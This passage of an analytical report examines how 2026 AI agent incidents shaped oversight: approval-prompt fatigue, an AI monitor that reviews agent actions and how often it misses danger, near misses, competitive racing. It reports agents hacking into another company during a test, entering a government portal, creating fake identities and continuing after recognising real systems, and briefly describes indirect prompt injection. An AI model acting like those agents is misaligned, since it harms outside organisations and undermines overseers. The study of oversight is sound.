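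The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented for approval before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of ordinary prompts. Part of the difference must come from people rejecting safe plans because they wanted the work done differently. The higher rate still shows that users object when the agent describes a whole course of action in words they can follow.

Some people had stopped relying on prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. In June, 5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had a rule that let the agent run any command. Another 43 per cent had approved in advance any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. The share of users with standing rules for commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. The prompts these users still saw covered only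 some of the agent's actions, and often didn't cover the dangerous ones.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

An experimenter has to know that a request is dangerous to find out whether people who approve it have checked it. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic then gave the same commands to *auto mode*, a feature in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

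The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 (89 per cent). The table combines the two results.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A company that used both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than with auto mode alone, because the testers caught few of the commands that auto mode missed. A person who catches few dangerous actions could still be a valuable second check if those are the ones that software misses.

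The testers also did worse later in their sessions, as approval fatigue would predict. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after answering 50 or more prompts. But they missed about 83 per cent even at the start, so fatigue within the session explains only the smaller part of the failure. The rest could come from habits the testers brought with them, from commands they did not understand, or from not caring much about the outcome.

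The testers had little reason to care, because they were working in an environment built for the study, where a bad command threatened neither their own files nor an employer's customers. Developers protecting their own machines would probably do better, particularly with deletions, which many in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they checked closely. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. In ordinary work, users may catch well over 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, but they would have to catch more than six times that share to match auto mode's result.

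Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the planted commands, and in Anthropic's March tests it wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. The same tests included 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and auto mode missed 17 per cent of those. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" some work without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the 89 per cent may overstate how well auto mode works when the user's intent is unclear.

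### A new default after the Hugging Face breach

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. This was three and a half weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, and about two weeks after Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. The new default removed most approval prompts, although the disclosures might have been expected to bring back closer human supervision. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps, and by November auto mode was the starting mode for Claude Code in the terminal and in a popular code editor on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

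Anthropic had introduced auto mode in March and spent several months testing it, so the breach did not cause the change. The company went ahead with it despite a month of alarming news about agents.

Anthropic argues that auto mode improves supervision rather than reducing it. Auto mode tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the ordinary approval prompts return. Auto mode also ignores standing rules broad enough to let the agent run anything, so it checks some commands that previously ran unchecked. Once, at Anthropic, it flagged commands that would have stopped processes across roughly 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and shut down training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

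Much of this argument is sound. A person who approves everything unread provides very little supervision, and auto mode would be a clear improvement for the quarter of sessions that had been running with prompts off. However, the new default did not automatically reach everyone who needed it most, because users who had already set a different default kept it, although some were invited to switch. The users it moved automatically had never chosen a mode and were still getting prompts.

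Anthropic compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions from real work in May and June 2026. Its safety systems had already flagged all the sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so the rates across all sessions could be far lower.

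Users chose their own modes, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Suppose serious harm occurs in 10 per cent of flagged sessions that touch a live system and in 1 per cent of the others, regardless of who approves the actions. If 59 per cent of the manual sessions but only 16 per cent of the auto mode sessions touched live systems, the overall rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, the same as Anthropic found, even if auto mode prevented nothing. Some difference of this kind is likely, because Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work. The bias could also run the other way if people who chose auto mode gave their agents longer and more ambitious tasks. Only assigning users to modes at random would show whether auto mode itself reduces serious harm.

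Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when customers leave agents running for longer. It brought in outsiders for some tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and the share that got through fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic made improvements. But Anthropic made the two comparisons with human approval itself. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click every few steps does not produce safe behaviour, but he points to the 11 per cent of dangerous commands that auto mode let through and asks for more independent confirmation. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes failures of the check that outside researchers have since reported.

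Auto mode is probably safer for someone who clicks through prompts, and the experiment is good evidence for this even if real users are several times better than the testers. It may not be safer for someone who reads and understands every request. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for such a person, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But a default mainly affects people who do not choose a setting, and they may not know that their work is high-stakes.

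Safer individual sessions could also lead people to delegate more. Anthropic reports that at business customers that adopted auto mode, people using it completed about 25 per cent more code changes. If auto mode did cause the difference between the 6.3 and 2.4 per cent figures, agents would have to run about 2.6 times as many comparable sessions before total serious harm returned to its old level. If the true benefit is smaller, much less additional use would cancel it.

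The Hugging Face breach changed very little of what individual users saw on their screens. The day after OpenAI's announcement, their agents presumably asked to read the same sorts of files and run the same sorts of tests as before, and almost all of those requests were still harmless. Some users may have read requests more carefully for a while. Anthropic's data on standing rules come from June, and its comparison of real sessions covers May and June, so both are too early to show a reaction. Any new caution would have had to last through hundreds more uneventful approvals, each of which gave users a small reason to go back to approving without checking.

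## How people interpret a failure

Habit helps explain why people stop checking agents while nothing goes wrong. When something does go wrong, its effect on deployment depends partly on what people think it shows. Someone who hears of the Hugging Face breach may conclude that agents are dangerous, that OpenAI ran a careless test, or that the agents must be very good at their work. Only the first is an obvious reason to use agents less.

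### Lucky escapes that look like successes

Suppose the shop owner's agent deletes a database, but the owner loses nothing because the agent happened to be connected to a test copy that day. The owner might conclude that the set-up is safe, or that only luck saved the customer records.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, use "near miss" only for cases in which chance produced the good outcome, and exclude last-minute rescues. The UK AI Security Institute's test was only partly a near miss by this definition, which is stricter than the everyday one. A maintainer rejected the agent's harmful code, but it was lucky that the maintainer was paying attention.

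People tend to treat near misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different. *Management Insights* (2008), which summarises the research, adds that participants thought the manager with the near miss deserved promotion more than one who had made the same decisions and failed.

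In one of the further experiments on what people choose after a near miss, all participants read data about failures, but only one group also read a final paragraph with near-miss information. People given this information were more likely to take the riskier option. They had not necessarily concluded that failure was less probable, but they felt safer. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that this feeling comes from association, while people work out probabilities by applying rules. If the same happens with agents, a manager could quote an accurate failure rate and still give an agent more access because its last near miss caused no harm.

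Feeling safer after a quiet period can be reasonable, because an owner who doesn't know how often an agent fails learns something from each day without trouble. A near miss should usually make the owner feel less safe. If the owner believed that the agent would wrongly delete a database once in 10,000 tasks, and it does so within the first 200, the belief is probably wrong, because the chance of a deletion so early would be only about 2 per cent at that rate. The owner should now expect deletions to be more frequent, even though this one did no harm.

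Google defends its own break-ins by saying that the model did no harm and stopped once it recognised the systems as real. It is treating them much as the participants treated a near miss. If the model would stop every time, luck had little to do with the outcome and Google has a good point. But an agent in the UK government's test carried on after noticing that it was on the real GitHub, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. That agent used another developer's model, so the incident does not refute Google, but it is a reason to ask for more than three cases before relying on a model to stop itself.

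Tinsley and colleagues found that people take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and are more likely to take precautions when they see it as one that almost happened. Organisations can influence which view people take. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes a study by Peter Madsen, a business professor, of two decades of anomalies on unmanned NASA flights. He found that staff were more likely to report near misses when NASA emphasised safety over other goals and stressed the project's significance. A company that logs its agents' harmless mistakes could learn from them before a mistake does damage, but its staff would need to think the mistakes were worth reporting.

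### Normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Cold weather had weakened its O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets. Hours before launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The temperature at lift-off was 36°F.

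The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster believing that managers had knowingly broken the rules. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that the records instead showed NASA had consistently followed its decision procedure. Engineers could not observe the O-rings in flight, so they inspected them after each return and fixed what had gone wrong, such as by adding heat-resistant putty. The shuttles kept coming back, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard *normalization of deviance*.

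NASA's review procedure helped weaken the standard. Each time the seals showed a sign of danger, NASA acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched again. At the next review, it compared the seals with what it had accepted last time rather than with the original standard. If reviewers accept a tenth more damage each time, the limit after ten reviews will be about 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6).

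NASA repeated this pattern even after the Challenger disaster, which the whole country had watched. Foam debris had regularly struck shuttles during launch, and managers seem to have worried less about it with each safe return. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, and another crew of seven died. Vaughan served on the board that investigated, which reported findings similar to those about Challenger. Since a fatal accident did not stop NASA from repeating the pattern, a deleted database at one company is unlikely to stop it at another.

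Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that companies increasingly let unreliable model output trigger consequential actions, then relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last time", and that temporary shortcuts become the new baseline. He is mainly concerned with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. A company that has never suffered such an attack may think its security is good when nobody has yet tried to attack it. Rehberger recommends putting access checks and other controls after the model, so that they work whatever the model produces.

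Willison (2025) recommended the essay in a post of the same name and asked whether anyone would care before prompt injection caused real economic harm and made headlines. The 2026 break-ins made headlines, and the use of agents kept growing. But they were only a partial test, because they did not come from prompt injection and most did little known economic damage. An expensive attack on ordinary customers could still get a stronger response.

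The shuttle comparison has two weaknesses. Researchers studied NASA because its shuttles crashed, and they write less about organisations that relaxed a rule without harm. Agents have also improved, so checking them less may sometimes be a sensible response to better evidence. Vaughan's account suggests distinguishing justified relaxation from drift by asking whether a company can state its original limit and the evidence that justified changing it. A company that says only that nothing has gone wrong so far is closer to NASA's position. Many companies may never have set a limit, which leaves no standard for detecting drift.

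### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Many headlines reported that OpenAI's agents had gone "rogue", which suggests rebellion or malice. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that there was neither. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test made up of 869 security scenarios, and OpenAI had connected a model without its usual guardrails to software that let it carry out attacks. The system was meant to get around restrictions and into servers. Newport thinks the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness in containing it, and that people outside cybersecurity have little to worry about personally. He cites a Financial Times report that early tests had prompted a warning about a possible "breakaway hacking incident".

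Several security specialists agree. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable says in TechRadar's *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’* (2026) that the word "rogue" gives companies a scapegoat for poor engineering. Raj Ananthanpillai, who runs the identity verification company Trua, calls the breach "purely governance and operational failure" in IT Brew's *Should IT pros worry about rogue AI agents?*. Both companies sell security services, so they benefit if customers believe better controls can solve the problem. But OpenAI's own record of missed warnings supports much of the diagnosis.

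Others see the breaches as warnings about the models. Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that modern AI systems "are not aligned with human intent". He expects developers to keep training more powerful models that take unintended actions to succeed at their tasks. The year before, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in a book that training can give a model drives its developers never intended. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, adds that better testing will not be enough, because models in ordinary use also have internet access. The models in the UK test created fake identities even after training meant to stop them from deceiving people.

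Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, takes a position between these two in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. He accepts "rogue" as a description of behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but does not use it to imply that the model had developed malicious goals. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, says in the same article that the agent did what it was told and cheated. Hobbhahn replies that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

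Both explanations can be true of the same breach, because a breach requires both an opening to do something forbidden and an agent that takes it. If one task in 100 has an opening and the agent takes one opening in 50, one task in 5,000 goes wrong. Newport and the executives emphasise how often openings arise, which OpenAI's careless test increased, while Christiano is concerned with how often the agent takes them. A customer can reduce openings by limiting permissions but has to rely on the developer to make the agent less likely to take them. A more capable model may also find openings that its predecessor would have missed, so openings can become more common even if the customer changes nothing.

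| | If the test set-up was at fault | If the breach was a warning about the model |
|---|---|---|
| What would reassure a customer | Proof that the developer has fixed its test environment | Evidence that the model refuses openings in realistic work |
| Effect of a more capable model | Little extra risk if the controls hold | More risk, because it may get around the controls |
| What the customer should do | Limit access, isolate the agent and monitor it | The same, and test each new model before giving it the old one's permissions |

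Customers can therefore take the first precautions without settling the argument. Montel recommends giving agents read-only access by default, requiring a person's approval for actions such as deleting data or moving money, and using software that stops an agent when its activity looks unusual. The approval step depends on people reading the requests, which Montel acknowledges need to be much easier to understand.

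The two explanations differ more in how they affect a customer's willingness to use agents. If OpenAI's test was at fault, a company that never runs hacking tests can reasonably carry on as before. That conclusion is too reassuring given the Medicare case, in which an agent with an ordinary research task found its own way into a government portal. Newport wrote within weeks of the breach, before the public knew of that case. Transformer, however, overstates the danger when it says that the cases suggest we cannot stop AI systems from seizing such opportunities. In the UK test, 112 of 122 runs included no unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, even with safeguards reduced.

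### When an incident makes an agent look more capable

Breaking into a well-defended company takes skill, so a buyer who was unsure whether agents could do difficult work may learn from an agent's break-in that they can, and become more interested in using one.

Suppose a buyer thinks there is an even chance that an agent is highly capable. An incident of a certain kind has a 20 per cent chance of happening if the agent is capable and a 5 per cent chance if it is weak. By Bayes' rule, the buyer multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of those two chances:

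(0.5 ÷ 0.5) × (0.20 ÷ 0.05) = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80 per cent. If a capable agent is worth 10 to the buyer (in thousands of dollars a month, say) and a weak one 2, the expected benefit rises:

- before the incident: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6
- after the incident: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4

The incident makes the agent more attractive unless it raises the buyer's expected loss from accidents by more than 2.4. A sensible buyer would also expect a larger loss after the incident, because a capable agent can do more damage. If the expected loss is 4 with a capable agent and 1 with a weak one, the buyer's overall expected loss rises from 2.5 to 3.4. That increase is only 0.9, so the agent still becomes more attractive. But the incident may also show that the agent ignores its limits. If that led the buyer to expect a loss of 6 from a capable agent, the overall expected loss would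 rise by 2.5, to 5, and the buyer would be slightly less willing to use the agent.

The result depends heavily on the type of incident. Deleting a database, as Replit's agent did, takes no unusual ability. If such a mistake is four times as likely from a weak agent as from a capable one, the same calculation cuts the probability that the agent is capable to 20 per cent and the expected benefit to 3.6. The result also depends on the buyer's starting belief. A buyer already 95 per cent sure that agents are capable can become only slightly more sure, so the Hugging Face breach would raise that buyer's expected benefit by only about 0.3. By the summer of 2026, many business customers had used agents for months and were probably closer to 95 per cent sure than to 50 per cent.

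There is little direct evidence that buyers reason this way. Newport writes that Anthropic gained credibility in cybersecurity from the excitement around its Mythos model, and that OpenAI was trying to catch up. A reputation for hacking ability can evidently be valuable, but Anthropic's came from a product launch, not an accident. Ramp's data also don't show businesses rushing to OpenAI in the month after it admitted its part in the breach. An experiment could test the idea by showing an account of the breach to some buyers but not others, then asking both groups how capable they think agents are, how much damage they expect agents to cause and what they would pay for them.

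Some critics suspect that developers publicise incidents for their own benefit. In *What do the latest "rogue AI" security incidents mean for businesses?*, Fabio Goncalves De Oliviera argues that the disclosures let developers present themselves as responsible companies that find risks early. They may also strengthen calls for strict regulation, which smaller competitors would find harder to afford. This criticism is mainly about a reputation for responsibility, but a company that announces that its model was powerful enough to break out of a test, and that it has dealt with the problem, can also gain a reputation for capability.

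Google and OpenAI were slow to disclose some of their cases, which suggests that developers did not welcome these incidents as publicity, since companies that wanted the attention would have disclosed them sooner. More plausibly, developers would have preferred no incident but chose flattering words once they had to disclose one. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach "unprecedented", which is accurate but also makes the model sound impressive. Whatever the motive, a disclosure can advertise the agent only if readers are more struck by its ability than by its developer's failure to control it.

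### Losing confidence after seeing a mistake

The best-known experiments on how people react to a machine's mistakes suggest the opposite. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could earn money from accurate forecasts and had to choose between a person's forecasts and a statistical model's. Some tasks were to predict business students' performance from their applications, and others were to rank US states by number of airline passengers. Before choosing, participants saw the results of the model's forecasts, a person's, both or neither. Four of the studies assigned these conditions at random, and in the fifth everyone saw both.

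The largest study had 1,036 participants and used the airline task, in which people's average error was nearly twice the model's. The table uses the counts in *Reproducing the original findings*, which reanalyzed the study's data and got the same results.

| Forecasts the participant had seen | Participants | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 267 | 54% |
| Their own | 261 | 60% |
| The model's | 253 | 44% |
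| Both | 255 | 42% |

Seeing the model perform cut the share of participants who chose it from about 57 to 43 per cent. Participants made larger errors than the model, but seeing those errors did not put them off their own forecasts in the same way. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. In the airline study, the model's forecast would have earned participants an average of 49 cents, against 30 cents for their own.

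Part of the loss of confidence was reasonable. Participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. Those who watched it lowered their estimate to about 15, which was still far too high. However, they were wrong to prefer their own forecasts, which were worse than the model's.

Agents differ from this model in ways that probably weaken the effect. Participants had to make their own forecasts whichever option they chose, so the model saved them no work, but giving up a coding agent can mean doing hours of work by hand. Participants also watched the model err several times in a few minutes, while most customers only read about the 2026 breaches. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see. People who approve an agent's work without reading it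 see few of its errors, so they may stay confident in it even if it makes many.

Later research suggests that aversion is not a fixed response to machines:

- **Control.** Dietvorst (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A stop button or an approval prompt could therefore keep people using an agent after a failure, whether or not it protects them.
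- **Learning.** In seven experiments, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers avoided algorithms that had erred partly because they assumed that algorithms could not learn from mistakes. Telling them otherwise reduced the aversion. Developers' announcements of fixes and improved models may have a similar effect.
- **Familiarity.** Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, told participants that either a person or an algorithm had missed 16 of 30 college applicants who went on to fail. When people normally did the job, participants rated the algorithm's errors at 5.01 out of 6 for seriousness and concern, and the person's at 4.23. When algorithms normally did it, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60.

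In the last result, the gap narrowed mainly because participants judged the person more harshly, while their view of the algorithm's mistake barely changed. As agents become the normal way to write software, people may not forgive agents' failures much more readily, but they may become less willing to go back to a human alternative.

In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) found no general preference for human answers to economic questions in a preregistered experiment. Participants judged answers by their stated source and had not first watched an algorithm fail, so the finding does not contradict the 2015 result. It suggests that distrust may depend on seeing mistakes, not simply on a dislike of machines.

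Surveys of business leaders show no obvious collapse of trust after July 2026. In KPMG's US survey, leaders became more confident of managing AI risks. But leaders can be confident in their own controls without trusting agents. A leader who blamed the Hugging Face breach on the models could have become more confident after buying better controls, while one who blamed OpenAI's test could trust the models as much as before. The surveys of leaders also don't measure what consumers thought. It would be useful for pollsters to ask the same people, before and after an incident, which tasks they would give an agent.

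A loss of trust may show first in which tasks people give an agent. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that they decided how far to trust it task by task. They seemed to withdraw trust mainly where an action was irreversible and other people would see it. The study also describes "delegation regret", in which users are unhappy that the agent did more than they meant to authorise, even if the work was correct. Students may differ from companies that use agents daily, but many companies report a similar division between low-risk and high-risk work. For example, a shop owner who reads about a deleted database may bar the agent from customer records but still have it write product descriptions.

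## Competitive pressure on developers and on the companies that use agents

A company can take an agent failure seriously and still not supervise its own agents more closely. Supervision takes staff time and slows work, so a company that adds it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

### Why two companies may both stop supervising

Suppose two insurers use agents to handle claims. Each can keep supervising them closely or stop. An insurer that stops saves money, cuts its prices and takes customers from a rival that still supervises. The table gives each insurer's yearly profit in millions of dollars, with the first insurer's figure first.

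| | Second insurer supervises | Second insurer stops |
|---|---|---|
| First insurer supervises | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First insurer stops | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The two insurers face a prisoner's dilemma. If the second insurer supervises, the first earns 3 by supervising and 4 by stopping. If the second stops, the first earns 1 by supervising and 2 by stopping. The first earns 1 more by stopping in either case, and the second faces the same choice, so both stop. Each then earns 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept supervising.

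Suppose the insurers read about another company's agent that made an expensive mistake, and let *d* be the extra loss the news leads them to expect from unsupervised agents. An insurer that stops supervising now earns 4 − *d* or 2 − *d*, compared with 3 or 1 if it supervises, so it goes back to supervising only if *d* is greater than 1. Say a serious failure would cost $20 million, and the insurers raise their estimate of its yearly chance from 2 to 5 per cent. The extra expected loss is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, so neither insurer changes anything, even though both now think the risk is two and a half times as high. If they raised their estimate to 8 per cent, *d* would be 1.2 and they would supervise again.

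Only losses that an insurer's own supervision can prevent count towards *d*. If the failure turns the public against AI and costs every insurer 1.5, careful or not, every figure in the table falls by 1.5 and stopping is still worth 1 more. Anthropic's prospectus for investors describes a loss of this sort. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that a serious incident involving any leading AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had done no harm.

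### The model in "Racing to the Precipice"

Developers face a harder version of this choice if the first to succeed takes most of the reward. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between *n* teams to build the first transformative AI:

- Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
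- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

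Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

*s* × *e* ÷ *μ* = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

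If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

How much risk a team takes depends on what it knows about the other teams' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, since it has little other hope of winning. When every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and it goes just fast enough that the runner-up stops trying to catch up. Its safety is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a race with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

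| What teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Having more teams increases the danger except when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win against many others. The danger is always lowest when teams know nothing about capability. Armstrong and colleagues found this surprising, but a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety.

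In the model, a single race has one winner, precautions always slow a team down, all teams feel the same enmity toward one another, and only the winner can cause a disaster. This fits the 2026 market for agents poorly, because several developers sell agents at once, the leader changes every few months, and an agent failure such as a deleted database does not end the competition. The model fits better if, as some developers believe, the first company to build AI that improves itself will gain a lasting lead.

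Teams in the model can't learn from an incident, because they already know how dangerous each level of safety is. A simple way to add learning is to value a disaster at −*D* instead of 0, with *D* rising after a frightening incident. The expected loss from cutting safety is then 1 + *D* times as large, and teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, choose *s* = *μ*(1 + *D*) ÷ (*e* × *n*). For the five teams in the table, a *D* of 0.5 raises safety from 0.4 to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 40 per cent. Even a small increase in fear helps because the teams can adjust their safety by degrees, whereas the insurers needed a large increase.

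An incident could also make the race more dangerous by making developers more hostile to each other. *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, a Wall Street Journal account of the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic's researchers at first took the Hugging Face breach as proof that their own approach was safer. A team that thinks its rival is reckless has more reason to try to beat it. The effect may not have lasted in this case, since Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins nine days after OpenAI's admission.

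### Racing in an experiment and in a newer model

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people cut corners less when doing so is riskier. The analysis covered 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and immediately paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

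Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60 per cent. This is discouraging if incidents work by making companies raise their estimate of a known risk. A company that had thought the risk was small might still react, because the contrast with the 10 per cent group was stronger. However, that contrast was not statistically significant after the first round.

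The rival's behaviour was a better predictor of unsafe choices. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, was less certain, reaching statistical significance in one version of the analysis but not in another. Both findings came from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, and the players risked only their own winnings. Still, the experiment suggests that a company may respond more to what its competitors do after an incident than to the incident itself.

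Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies similar reasoning to three developers who start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and end with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent.

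Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing developers would put half of their computing power into research. The model's figures are therefore not forecasts, and it cannot show that developers are racing. It is more useful for studying what happens when one developer slows down alone. In the model, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring.

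Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on September 29. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race because each developer still gains as much from speeding up as before.

Complete openness would slow the race between developers. If every developer published its research findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would move at the pace set by the common rule. The earlier finding that information is dangerous came from a model in which teams learn about each other's progress but do not share their research. A team that learns its rival is ahead still has to catch up, unless it also receives the rival's methods. OpenAI and Anthropic revealed something about their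 positions when they published training figures in November and December, but they did not share their methods. Outsiders would need such figures to check an agreement, so publishing them may be worthwhile even if it intensifies the rivalry for a while.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic watch each other closely. In early September, an internal OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famously difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had tried it after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already succeeded, and its staff treated the result as a victory in a commercial race, according to Hindustan Times. In June, Anthropic had announced that it was on a path towards AI that improves itself. Less than a week later, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they were building an automated AI researcher. Both companies also called for a way to slow development if necessary.

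This shows rivalry, but not that either company cut safety to keep up. The release of Claude Opus 5.5 comes closer to showing this. Anthropic released the model ten days after its chief executive called for slower progress, and *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS that draws on Reuters, describes it as an answer to the success of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic said the call applied to future models that could fully automate AI research, not to current ones. That position is coherent, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest in selling the new model.

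Anthropic's prospectus gives commercial reasons for not falling behind. The company told investors that new models drive its customers' use, and therefore its revenue. In its latest quarter, more than 80 per cent of revenue came from models less than six months old. Many of its largest customers have no long contracts and could leave. Anthropic also warned that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, as TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports. It has promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers regardless of its sales, so a year of weak sales would do it more financial harm.

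The 80 per cent figure mostly shows that customers switch to the newest model on offer, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that a developer would lose too much business by pausing. Many of those customers presumably moved from one Claude model to the next. If Anthropic had released nothing for six months, some would have gone to a rival and others would have kept paying for the old model, but the figure doesn't show how many would have done each. Anthropic's growth does seem to have suffered when its models compared badly with OpenAI's. Its revenue grew 45 per cent in the third quarter, after 145 per cent in the second, and in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes part of the slowdown to weaker models. Even with the slowdown, 45 per cent in three months is fast growth.

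Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning about competitors is weak evidence of how a company makes decisions. David Hsu of the Wharton School takes the warnings more seriously. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, he said Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

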